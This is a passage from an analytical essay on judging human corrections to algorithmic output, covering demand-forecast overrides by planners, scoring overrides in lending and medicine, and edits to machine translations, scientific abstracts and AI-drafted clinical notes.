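Some defenders of FVA want to change the standard version. About half a year earlier, de Kok (2023), in *A Critical Review of Forecast Value Added*, had proposed changes to its formula, its error measure and the way it groups forecasts. In SAS's *Vandeput's Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting (book excerpt)* (2021), Vandeput advised recording the time each team spends as well as its value added, and using weighted measures for the most critical items. Recording time partly answers Doherty's complaint about cost.

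Baker, who built the model of override characteristics mentioned earlier, answered the financial objection in a debate that Lokad hosted in January 2025. He cited a survey of eight consumer goods companies which found that a 1% reduction in forecast error saved about $1.7 million in over-forecasting costs and about $1 million in under-forecasting costs per billion dollars of revenue. This is evidence that accuracy usually pays, but the sample is small, and a manager can't tell from an average whether a particular correction changed an order. Baker also argued that nobody can isolate the financial return on one forecast, because purchasing, manufacturing and transport decisions all affect the result. Chybalski's *Forecast value added* similarly uses accuracy as a stand-in for the benefits of forecasting because those benefits are very difficult to measure.

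In the Lokad debate, the company's chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, took the other side. He wants marketing staff to report planned promotions and how much they will spend, so that an expert can add this to the model and test it on past data straight away. This seems better than an override when there have been similar promotions before. Baker replied that some events don't repeat, which leaves nothing to test the model on, so someone still has to make a judgment.

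### When the outcome is missing or the correction changes it

Demand forecasts are relatively easy to score because customers buy roughly the same amount whatever number the planner enters. The main exception is when a shop runs out of stock. If software forecasts 100 units, a planner cuts this to 80, and the shop stocks and sells 80, the planner's forecast looks perfect even if another 20 customers left with nothing. The analyst needs a record of stockouts to catch this.

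An edited email or summary can't be checked against an outcome such as a sales figure, so people have to compare it with the original draft. The raters should not include the editor, and they should see the two versions in random order without knowing which one came from the system. They also need the source material, because an edit can make a text smoother but less accurate. Suppose reviewers edited 200 of 1,000 drafts, and raters preferred the edited version in 110 cases, preferred the draft in 60 and had no preference in 30. The edits have a net preference of 25 percentage points. Spread over all 1,000 drafts, including the 800 that nobody changed, the gain is 5 points.

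If there had been only 20 edited drafts and the raters had split 11 to 6 with 3 ties, the percentages would be the same, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in six. A preference count also gives improving a greeting the same weight as removing a false promise of a refund, so the raters should record serious errors separately and also look for them in a sample of the unchanged drafts.

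Lending is harder to score because the decision determines which outcomes the bank sees. When a loan officer approves an applicant the software recommended declining, the bank learns whether the applicant repays. It never learns this about applicants the officer declines against the software's recommendation, so it can score only the approvals. Suppose an officer overrules the software to approve 100 loans, of which 90 earn $500 each and 10 lose $5,000 each. These overrides lose $5,000 overall, despite a 90% repayment rate. But the same officer may have saved the bank far more by declining bad loans that the software would have approved, and the log doesn't record those savings.

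In medicine, a good correction can look like a mistake. Suppose software estimates that each of 100 patients has a 10% risk of deteriorating. A doctor raises the estimate to 40% and treats them all, and 10 of them deteriorate. If the estimates are scored against what happened, as a sales forecast would be, the software was exactly right and the doctor was off by 30 percentage points. But if 40 patients would have deteriorated without treatment, the doctor was right and prevented 30 cases. If the treatment did nothing, the software was right and the doctor treated 100 people for no benefit. The log is the same in both cases, and the sign-and-size condition can't tell them apart because it assumes that the reviewer's actions don't change the true value.

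Comparing these patients with untreated ones doesn't solve the problem either, since doctors tend to treat those who look sickest. The hospital needs to know what would have happened to similar patients under the software's recommendation, and the most reliable way to find out is to assign some cases at random, where that is safe and ethical.

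## Size and direction in demand forecasting records

Demand forecasting avoids most of these difficulties, so it is a good place to test whether the size and direction of a correction predict its value.

### Raising and lowering forecasts at four companies

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts, with matching sales figures, from four companies: a retailer, a food company, the British subsidiary of an American drug company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. They found that larger corrections tended to improve accuracy more, that smaller ones often made forecasts worse, and that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

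The overall correction rate depends heavily on whether the retailer is included. Fildes and Goodwin give an average of 75%, which must exclude the retailer, where planners changed about 8% of forecasts. In the 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, which uses nearly the same data, planners changed only 19% of all forecasts because the retailer supplied 84% of them.

The working paper also gives the errors before and after correction. The table covers only the forecasts that planners changed.

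| Forecasts | Number | Average error | Median error | Wrong-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at picking which forecasts to raise but bad at judging how much to raise them. The median forecast they raised went from about 10% below actual sales to about 9% above. The median forecast they lowered went from 14% above actual sales to 2% below, which is close to ideal.

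More than a third of the manufacturers' upward corrections were wrong-sided. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that preventing half of these would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. They wondered whether planners had got the timing wrong, for instance by expecting a promotion to lift sales a month too early. In that case the next correction should usually have gone the right way. But 33% of the corrections that followed a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, about the same as the overall rate.

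In the 2007 article, the manufacturers' corrections reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points, and Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the reduction would have been over 20 points if upward corrections had been banned. These two figures don't seem to cover the same forecasts. In the working paper, corrections reduced the error by 20.3 points on the forecasts planners lowered and increased it by 10.5 on those they raised, for a net reduction of 3.6 across all 7,405. A ban would have kept the 20.3-point reduction, but only on the lowered forecasts, so the error across all 7,405 would have fallen by about 9 points. That would still be a big improvement, but the case for a ban also rests on a measure that penalises upward corrections, and by the median, raising forecasts helped slightly.

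Fildes and Goodwin want planners to raise forecasts more carefully and with better market information. They don't recommend a ban, which they consider unrealistic for most companies.

They sorted one manufacturer's corrections by size into four equal groups. They describe this company as typical of the three manufacturers. The gains tended to grow with size, and corrections that lowered the forecast did much better than those that raised it. The working paper splits each company's corrections at the median size and counts how many in each half went in the right direction.

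| Corrections | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 77% | 82% |

Larger corrections were in the right direction more often than smaller ones in all four rows. But the retailer's small cuts were in the right direction more often than anyone's large increases, so an auditor who sorted these corrections by size alone would have misjudged many of them.

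### Which patterns held elsewhere

Four companies could easily be unusual. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Upward corrections were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones typically improved them, particularly when large. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), an earlier article on the six datasets, adds that smaller corrections had smaller effects, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

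Corrections improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. But planners with no useful information, correcting unbiased forecasts, would raise the average error on nearly every product, given enough months. The result therefore suggests that some planners had useful information, or at least had noticed that the software's forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

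Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite ranges of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy and 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias, presumably meaning the share of products that improved. A manager can therefore learn very little about their own planners from the average across companies.

Most discouragingly, Fildes and colleagues found in the reanalysis only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues with little or no predictive value. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger.

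The asymmetry was even more extreme at a sporting goods manufacturer that Jeff Baker studied for a 2018 master's thesis at MIT, *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*. Planners there changed 700 of 703 forecasts. Lowering 355 of them reduced their average percentage error from 180% to 69%, but raising the other 345 increased theirs from 54% to 200%. Together, the changes raised the average error from about 118% to 134%.

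Before planners adjusted them, the forecasts they lowered were more than three times as inaccurate as the ones they raised, so there was far more error to remove. Comparing downward with upward changes therefore partly means comparing attempts to fix very inaccurate forecasts with attempts to fix fairly good ones. Baker lists changes to accurate forecasts among the common mistakes, along with small changes and changes made to match a financial goal.

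Baker then tried to predict which overrides would help. Size in units is a poor guide on its own, because 50 extra units is a large change for a product whose sales rarely vary by more than 10 but a small one for a product whose sales vary by hundreds. So Baker removed the trend and seasonal pattern from each product's sales, measured how much the remainder varied, and divided the override by that. In one model, a logistic regression, this scaled size was by far the most statistically significant predictor. The other inputs included the accuracy of the software's forecasts and a test for patterns left over in the data.

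Four classification methods predicted whether an override would improve the forecast by more than 5%, and all four were right between 80% and 82% of the time. The published figures imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right roughly two-thirds of the time, so the models added perhaps 15 percentage points. That is a useful gain, and it supports looking at size in context. To use such a model on new overrides, an auditor would have to measure the software's accuracy on past periods, because nobody knows this month's error when the planner makes the change.

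### Overrides that all went one way

All these studies compare forecasts with sales, and none was randomised. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha addressed both limitations in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a randomised experiment that measured profit at an American car parts retailer. The company had a tool that flagged underperforming products for stores to clear from their shelves. Its buyers could overrule the tool and keep a product, and they did so 71% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022).

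The retailer wanted to know whether the buyers' overrides came from pride or knowledge. For 12 months, in a trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the overrides while a random selection of other stores ignored them. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that stores following the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for products new to the market, the overrides increased profitability by more than 23%. The losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

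Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest that the tool had little sales history to learn from when a product was new, whereas buyers could ask suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. The manufacturers therefore see early which parts are failing, and interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers talked about this all the time. This explanation fits the result well, but the trial didn't test it directly.

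Every override went in the same direction, towards keeping a product, and a decision to keep or drop a product has no size. An auditor therefore could not have used size or direction to tell good overrides from bad ones, but the product's age separated them very well.

### Why planners change forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the success of large corrections to the courage it takes to make them. A planner who doubles a forecast and is wrong will have to answer to senior managers, so most planners do it only with a very good reason. Planners with less reliable information hedge by making a smaller change. Petropoulos and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act, which fits this account.

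The direction counts are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers did not observe how reliable the planners' information was, so they used the size of the correction as a proxy, assuming that only confident planners make large changes. Large corrections went in the right direction more often, but the counts don't show whether good information was the cause. A planner might also make a large correction because the software's forecast was obviously absurd, which takes no private knowledge to see.

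Large corrections can also have bad causes. Size is at best a sign of confidence, and people can be confident for poor reasons. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that a planner whose last correction went badly wrong may overreact to the latest sales figure, which is partly random, and make another large correction. Feddersen reports that they found several kinds of harmful adjustment that such biases could explain.

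Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor record of upward corrections. This explains why planners raised forecasts that needed lowering, but planners who generally expect high sales should also cut too little. The working paper claims to find this, since more of the manufacturers' cuts were too small (47%) than too large (25%). But another 28% were in the wrong direction, and together with the cuts that were too large, they left slightly more than half of the lowered forecasts below actual sales. So the planners seem optimistic about good news in particular, and fairly realistic about bad news.

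Part of the difference may arise because nobody can cut a forecast by more than 100%, while increases have no limit. The manufacturers' typical increase was 20% and their typical cut was 14%, but the averages were 58% and 22%, so a minority of the increases must have been very large.

Pressure from sales and marketing would also produce optimism about good news, because those departments run the promotions and believe in them. The working paper cites a study of product managers at a multinational, 92% of whom thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. The study didn't explore the direction of that influence, which probably varies by company. In a survey of American forecasters, 70% preferred to forecast too low, while a British survey found no preference either way. Salespeople who earn a bonus for beating the forecast have a reason to push it down, so an auditor at such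 a company shouldn't assume that upward corrections are the suspicious ones.

If people make small changes only to show that they have reviewed a forecast, those changes should be right about half the time. The manufacturers' small increases come close, at 55%. Their small cuts were right 63% of the time, which is too often for changes made only for show. People hedging on weak but real information would produce something like this, and the log probably contains both kinds of change.

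Fildes and Goodwin also heard planners explain random movements. One said that sales had jumped because customers were stocking up before a price rise. The explanation for why this hadn't happened the year before was high interest rates. People don't easily give up such explanations. The working paper describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making needless adjustments even though a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

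More information can make this worse. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, note that much of what planners hear about an upcoming promotion has no predictive value, or none that anyone has established. Such information may also distract them from the average effect of past promotions, which is usually a sensible starting point.

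### Why asking for larger corrections would backfire

Planners choose how large a correction to make. If they make large corrections when they have strong information, the benefit comes from the information. A manager who reads that large corrections help and small ones don't, and therefore tells planners to make larger ones, would then increase the size of corrections without giving planners better information.

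In an invented example, a planner raises 100 of the software's forecasts. For each of ten, a customer has announced a big order that will put demand 100 units above the forecast, and the planner cautiously adds 80. The planner adds 5 units to each of the other 90 on a hunch. Half of those 90 software forecasts are 10 units too low, and half are 10 units too high.

| Policy | Effect of the ten informed corrections | Effect of the 90 hunches | Total error removed |
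|---|---|---|---|
| Planner chooses freely | 800 units removed | No net change | 800 |
| Every correction must be at least 50 units | 800 units removed | 3,600 units added | −2,800 |
| No corrections below 50 units | 800 units removed | Planner makes none | 800 |

The log from the first month would show large corrections removing 80 units of error each and small ones removing none, and applying the boldness rule to these results would be disastrous. Discouraging small corrections is much safer, since it only saves the planner's time. But a planner who likes a hunch can enlarge the correction to pass the threshold, which puts the company back in the second row.

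The ten informed corrections in this example were too small, so larger ones would have helped. An auditor would learn this from the correction slope for informed corrections, not from the observation that large corrections beat small ones.

In the real data, the large increases should have been smaller. In the working paper, forecasts became more biased as corrections grew, usually by ending up too high. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to planners increasingly overweighting information they considered important. Large corrections were therefore more likely to go in the right direction but also more likely to go much too far. Encouraging these planners to make larger corrections would have worsened this overshooting, which was their main fault.

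*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions. Planners were accurate about direction and the size of cuts, but inaccurate about the size of increases. The researchers used these results to design a method that needs much less involvement from planners. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and people in an online experiment spent 38% less time on planning. If a company can reduce its planners' involvement this much without losing accuracy, much of their work on choosing exact sizes was probably unnecessary.

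### The retailer's planners were estimating something else

The retailer has the worst figures in the four-company study, but its planners were often estimating safe stock levels rather than expected sales. A stock level that covers demand in five weeks out of six is, by design, too high 83% of the time when scored as a sales forecast, and 83% of the forecasts these planners raised were too high.

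In a hypothetical example, software forecasts sales of 500 units for each of four products. The planner knows exactly how many units of each will sell and adds 50 as a safety margin.

| Actual sales | Planner's figure | Correction | Needed correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 450 | −50 | −100 | 100 | 50 |
| 480 | 530 | +30 | −20 | 20 | 50 |
| 500 | 550 | +50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
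| 560 | 610 | +110 | +60 | 60 | 50 |

Scored as forecasts, these corrections raise the total error from 180 to 200. The single cut looks helpful, but the three increases raise their combined error from 80 to 150, and one of them is in the wrong direction. Anyone reading this log would blame optimism and recommend restricting upward corrections, although the planner foresees demand perfectly and is not optimistic. Removing the margin of 50 would reduce every error to zero.

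If the real planners wanted safe stock levels, the forecasts they lowered should have included a margin too, but only about 46% of those were above actual sales. Stocking to those forecasts would have left the shelves empty more than half the time. The planners seem to have added a margin to some products and not to others. Fildes and Goodwin thought the planners were taking on too much by estimating the effect of promotions and the need for spare stock in a single step. They recommended forecasting the most likely demand first and then adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

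Asking planners what they are aiming for may not reveal what influences their forecasts. In the working paper, the forecasters interviewed at all four companies, including the retailer, said accuracy was an objective. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which stock targets influenced people's forecasts even though they were told to give the most likely demand and were rewarded for accuracy. In their own experiment, with 313 participants in Australia and the Netherlands, most of them experienced forecasters, the tendency to forecast too high was stronger when a product was on promotion and the stock target was high. The tendency was not noticeably different for perishable products, even though unsold perishables go to waste.

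The direction of a correction can sometimes help to distinguish one aim from another. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm selects the size of box for workers to use. The algorithm doesn't account for the fact that some items fold or compress, so workers can sometimes use their knowledge of the items to choose a smaller box. When workers choose a larger box, the researchers suspect that they are saving effort in packing. An auditor who counted only how often workers overruled the algorithm would not separate these two kinds of correction.

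### Language models that adjust forecasts

*Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared the accuracy of retail forecasts made by 123 people and five chatbots. ChatGPT-4 and Bing were about as accurate as the people, and the other three were worse. Both the people and the chatbots made larger errors during promotions. All five chatbots are long out of date.

A newer system's clearest success came from a large cut made for a good reason, which is also the kind of correction that works best when people make it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* tested its automated adjuster on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. The baseline model forecast normal sales through the Spring Festival of 2026, when demand on the route collapsed. The adjuster looked up the same point in previous lunar years and cut the forecast for the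 holiday and the days before it. The average error over the holiday fell from 857 tickets a day to 102. This case covers one holiday on one route, and the information the baseline lacked was the widely known date of that holiday, so it is little evidence of how well the adjuster would make subtler judgments.

A broader test produced more mixed results. *JudgeCast* used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to adjust a forecasting model's predictions of electricity use, retail sales and electricity prices in five markets. Without any record of past adjustments to learn from, the language model reduced squared error on six of the seven datasets and absolute error on five. For one electricity market, squared error fell by 10% while absolute error rose by 7%. That can happen when adjustments reduce some very large errors but worsen many forecasts that were already close.

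Asking the model to assess each influence separately before choosing a number didn't fix this. Squared error fell on five of the seven datasets, but absolute error fell on only two. Adding feedback worked. Once the real figures were in, the full system generated alternative assessments, worked out which would have led to the best adjustment, and saved the successful ones as examples. With these examples to consult, it reduced both kinds of error on all seven datasets.

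The link between size and good reasons may be weaker for language models. Fildes and Goodwin attribute it to planners' fear of embarrassment, and a model has no career to protect. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) gave several models a standard exercise in which they repeatedly order stock before seeing demand. GPT-4 and a small Llama model often made disproportionately large adjustments after their smallest errors. In one version of the exercise, GPT-4o moved its order towards the previous round's demand after 82.5% of its smallest errors and all of its largest. People left their orders unchanged more than 60% of the time, even after large errors. If demand is random from round to round, the last figure doesn't help predict the next, so moving the order isn't necessarily the better response.

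Direction may depend on which model a company uses. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. If a model gives a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, 15 points are unaccounted for, and the researchers use such gaps to measure bias without needing to know the true odds. Fourteen of the models were biased towards optimism, and only Anthropic's most advanced models were biased towards pessimism. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training set the direction of the bias and pushed different model families in opposite directions. The study used probability questions, not sales forecasts, but if the bias carries over, a company that switches models could see excessive increases one year and excessive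 cuts the next.

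## Edits to machine-written text: translations, abstracts and clinical notes

Evaluators of edited text have to choose how to measure an edit's size, its direction and whether it helped, and each choice can change how they judge the reviewer. With a sales forecast, the size and direction of a correction are obvious, and actual sales eventually show whether it helped.

### Measuring how much a text changed

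An analyst can measure edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions) in words or characters. Dividing it by the length of the text normalises it, so ten changes to a short email count for more than ten changes to a long report.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of professional translators, used the sentence "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses." Deleting "No" changes one of its ten words, or 10%, and reverses the finding. Rewriting the sentence as "The principal diagnoses did not differ significantly" preserves the finding but takes ten edits, or 100% by the same measure.

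The measured amount of editing also depends on which length the edits are divided by. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital pilot in which the software vendor divided the number of word edits by the length of the final note. By that formula, cutting a note from 200 words to 100 counts as a 100% change, while expanding one from 100 words to 200 counts as only 50%, although each takes 100 edits. Doctors who trim their drafts therefore appear to edit more heavily than doctors who add to them. Moving text also inflates the figure. If a doctor moves a 30-word paragraph elsewhere in a long note, the software can count 30 deletions and 30 insertions, although every word of the paragraph was kept.

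Edit distance compares only the first version with the last. A keystroke log also includes the sentence that someone wrote, reconsidered and deleted.

### Which way an edit goes

The simplest way to describe an edit's direction is whether it makes the text longer or shorter. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by three language models from 2024. Deletions made up 18% of the writers' edits, insertions 8%, and replacements the rest.

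Clinicians insert more often than they delete when they edit notes that AI drafts from their conversations with patients, the opposite of the pattern in AI fiction. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements in 200 notes. The comparison is rough because the two studies define these operations differently. But the difference makes sense, because AI fiction contains a lot of padding and clinical drafts often leave out things the doctor wanted to record.

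The direction of an edit can also mean whether it raises or lowers some property of the text, such as the literalness of a translation, which is how closely it follows the words and sentence structure of the original. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, scored literalness from 0 to 1 by combining six automatic measures, such as the share of words with a counterpart in the other language. They tested the measures on idioms. A French translation of "I have other fish to fry" that mentions fish should score as more literal than one that uses a French idiom.

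The researchers then scored how literal human translations from English into 54 languages were before and after human revision. Revisers more often made texts less literal (44% of those they changed) than more literal (29%), and the score hardly moved for the other 27%. The score misses many useful corrections, such as fixing a wrong date, which barely affects how literal a translation is.

A freer translation isn't necessarily a better one. Marmonier and colleagues also asked language models to improve their own translations up to five times, and the translations generally became less literal with each attempt. This seems to have helped Qwen3-32B, for which an automatic estimate of translation errors fell from 6.1 on the first attempt to 4.9 on the fifth, but hurt Gemma 4 31B, for which it rose from 3.5 to 4.1. The models often stopped before the fifth attempt, so the first and last figures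 don't cover the same texts.

The models changed 87% to 99% of the human drafts they revised, while human revisers changed about half. The humans were very slightly more likely to change a literal draft than a free one, while the models were more likely to change a free one. Yet most of the models, like the humans, usually made the drafts they changed less literal. An auditor who looked only at the direction of the changes could conclude that the models revise like people.

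### How highlighting changed translators' edits

Sarti and colleagues recruited 42 professional translators to test whether highlighting possible errors helps people correct machine translations. Six prepared reference edits and 12 judged quality. The other 24 edited machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, half working into Italian and half into Dutch.

The researchers divided these 24 among four conditions, with a similar mix of fast and slow workers in each. One group saw plain text. The others saw highlights that came from three different sources:

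- words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- words about which the translation model was uncertain
- words that a separate model, trained to detect translation errors, had flagged

Highlights more than doubled the share of text that Italian translators edited. Dutch translators edited about a third less with highlights than without, but that difference was not statistically significant. Human assessors also counted the errors left in a sample of the passages. The table gives averages per translator.

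| Highlights | Italian: text edited | Italian: major errors left | Dutch: text edited | Dutch: major errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | – | 55 | – | 39 |
| None | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |
| Error-detection model | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |

The Italian translators without highlights edited the least and removed 36 of the 55 major errors. Those who saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty edited more than twice as much and removed only 13. Among the Dutch translators, two groups whose edit rates differed by one percentage point left 18 and 32 major errors. Each group had only three people in each language, so a larger study could easily rank the highlights differently. But no one could have told from these edit rates which groups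 removed the most errors.

In this study, the Italian team that edited 5% of the text left fewer major errors than the one that edited 16%. Only the team that edited more had an error-detection tool, and a manager who didn't know that could mistake the other team's lighter editing for carelessness. Applying a standard discount for the tool's highlights wouldn't fix the comparison, because highlights went with more editing in one language and less in the other. A company that redesigns its review screen should likewise expect the amount of editing in its correction log to shift, even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

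Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain why the results differed between the two languages, but individual habits could also explain it. The three Dutch translators without highlights edited 2%, 10% and 19% of the medical texts, and the heaviest editor changed 32% of the social media posts. One such translator can raise the average of a three-person group enough that every other group seems to edit less.

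The study's design partly solves this problem. All 24 translators began with a batch in the same interface and finished with a batch without highlights, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. A company could get a similar baseline by occasionally giving all its reviewers the same batch on the same screen.

The assessors also scored each passage from 0 to 100 before and after editing. Editing improved quality in every setting, and at most levels of starting quality the gains were close to the maximum possible. The worst passages gained most, partly because a passage that starts at 90 can gain only 10 points. By contrast, an automatic quality measure showed no improvement in the medical texts at any level of starting quality.

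The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms, to see how many the translators would fix. Translators without highlights fixed 44% of them, and those with highlights fixed 60% to 63%. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, but translators who saw them still left 40% of the errors uncorrected. The missing "No" from the earlier example was especially hard to catch. Half of the translators without highlights corrected it, and none of the groups with highlights did better.

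Most translators who had seen highlights said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing. Asking reviewers how an interface affects them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the effect.

### Weak abstracts got better and strong ones got worse

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed keystroke logs from people who revised abstracts of computer science papers. Each of the 45 papers had two abstracts, the original and an AI-written version. Participants had a financial incentive to make edits that independent reviewers would accept.

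The 869 logs contain about 236,000 edits, or roughly 270 per session. The researchers grouped these into 3,941 bursts of continuous work and sorted the bursts into four kinds: substitution, or replacing text in place (30%), expansion (28%), pruning (23%) and restructuring (19%).

In this analysis, a program, not a human, scored the quality of the writing using more than 20 linguistic measures. The measures cover five properties: agency (whether it is clear who does what), economy, sentence structure, coherence, and the placement of context and claims. Passive sentences, filler words and long gaps between subject and verb lower the score. An editor who replaced a true but clumsy statement with a false one in concise, active prose would raise the score.

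Passages that started with low scores tended to improve. Substitution raised the standardised agency score by 0.47 in the lowest quarter for agency and lowered it by 0.43 in the highest. The other properties followed much the same pattern, and in the highest quarter every kind of edit lowered the average score on every property. Overall, the abstracts changed little. The AI-written ones lost some agency and gained a little economy, and the originals showed no statistically significant change on any property.

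Da Silva and colleagues conclude that people repair the weakest writing but tend to harm the best.

They also found that what editors knew about a draft affected how they edited it. When editors with at least a master's degree knew that AI had written the abstract, restructuring fell from 38% of their bursts to 22% and substitution rose from 23% to 41%. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so differences between the drafts are unlikely to explain the change. Two departments could review identical drafts and produce different logs if only one of them labels AI output.

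### Could this be regression to the mean?

Regression to the mean can raise the scores of weak passages and lower those of strong ones even when editors have no effect on quality. A passage's score partly reflects accidents of wording. One that happens to contain two passive sentences will score badly, though the same writer might have scored near the average on another attempt. The lowest-scoring passages include many unlucky ones like this, and the highest-scoring include many lucky ones, so almost any rewrite will raise the average of the first group and lower that of the second.

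Let r be the correlation between scores before and after editing, and assume that editing leaves the average and spread of the scores unchanged. A passage that starts z standard deviations from the average will end, on average, only rz from it. The expected change is therefore

−(1 − r)z

If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest-scoring quarter of passages averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean before editing. With a correlation of r = 0.7 between scores before and after editing, those passages would gain an average of 0.38 standard deviations and the highest quarter would lose 0.38, even if the editors made no overall improvement.

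Da Silva and colleagues' figures fit regression to the mean well. For substitution, the lowest quarter gained an average of 0.41 across the five properties, and the highest quarter lost an average of 0.36. For expansion, the gain and the loss were both about 0.25. The overall change was close to zero, as regression to the mean would predict.

The slopes are also consistent with regression to the mean. The standardised slopes relating a passage's starting score to its later change ranged from −0.23 to −0.39. Regression to the mean alone would produce a slope of −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between scores before and after editing, so an r between about 0.7 and 0.9 would be enough. This is approximate, because the researchers' model also adjusted for other factors, but correlations of that size are plausible for modest edits to a short text.

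Scores also became less spread out after editing, for all five properties and both kinds of abstract. Regression to the mean shouldn't shrink the spread, whereas real improvements to the lowest-scoring abstracts and real damage to the highest-scoring ones would. But about ten people edited each abstract, and the comparison appears to average their versions, which would also shrink the spread.

Second, restructuring had weaker effects than substitution. If edits only swapped one chance wording for another, restructuring, as the heavier form of rewriting, should have moved scores closer to the average. However, each of the lowest-scoring groups contained only 38 to 55 restructured passages, so those estimates are very uncertain.

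Regression to the mean can't explain one of the gains in the same study. The researchers had language models edit the abstracts using a rubric based on the quality measures. On agency, abstracts in the lower half rose on average from the 26th percentile to the 60th, while those in the upper half fell only from the 75th to the 71st, so the overall average rose by about 15 points.

On coherence, the lower half rose from the 25th percentile to the 36th and the upper half fell from the 74th to the 60th. The overall average fell slightly, so this looks much more like regression to the mean. Even the gain in agency may not mean much to a reader, because the rubric given to the models specified what the program would reward.

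So the human editors may have repaired weak passages and spoiled strong ones, or they may have done neither. One way to find out would be to select the weak passages using half of the measures and assess the change using the other half, which would remove much of the effect of chance. Another would be to compare the edits with paraphrases of the same passages by people who were not trying to improve them. Blind human ratings would also help, especially if different raters scored the text before and after editing.

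The translation study is less open to this objection because people judged quality and found gains across the whole set. Regression to the mean could exaggerate the gains for the worst translations, but it can't explain the overall improvement.

### What clinicians change, and why

Many doctors now use AI tools that listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. Guo and colleagues categorized 713 edits that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, made to such drafts. An edit could belong to several categories.

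| What the edit involved | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40% |
| Symptoms | 30% |
| Medication | 27% |
| Diagnosis | 26% |
| Past medical history | 19% |
| Social circumstances | 18% |
| Swapping everyday words and jargon | 7% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3% |

The researchers didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were accurate, so the table can't be read as a count of factual errors that doctors fixed. Some edits probably were fixes. A clinician who changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, for example, was presumably correcting a mistake. But the medication category includes both replacing a wrong dose and adding a dose that the draft left out.

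The same research group then asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, report four main reasons:

- professional style and easier reading, which 26 clinicians mentioned
- the precision and completeness that a specialty requires, which 25 mentioned
- billing, legal protection and matching claims to the evidence, which 25 mentioned
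- correcting inaccuracies, which 17 mentioned

The fewest interviewees gave accuracy as a reason for editing. Accuracy may still account for a large share of the changes, because these figures count people rather than edits and the interviewers had shown the interviewees examples of common edits. But the interviews make it hard to treat every edit as a corrected error.

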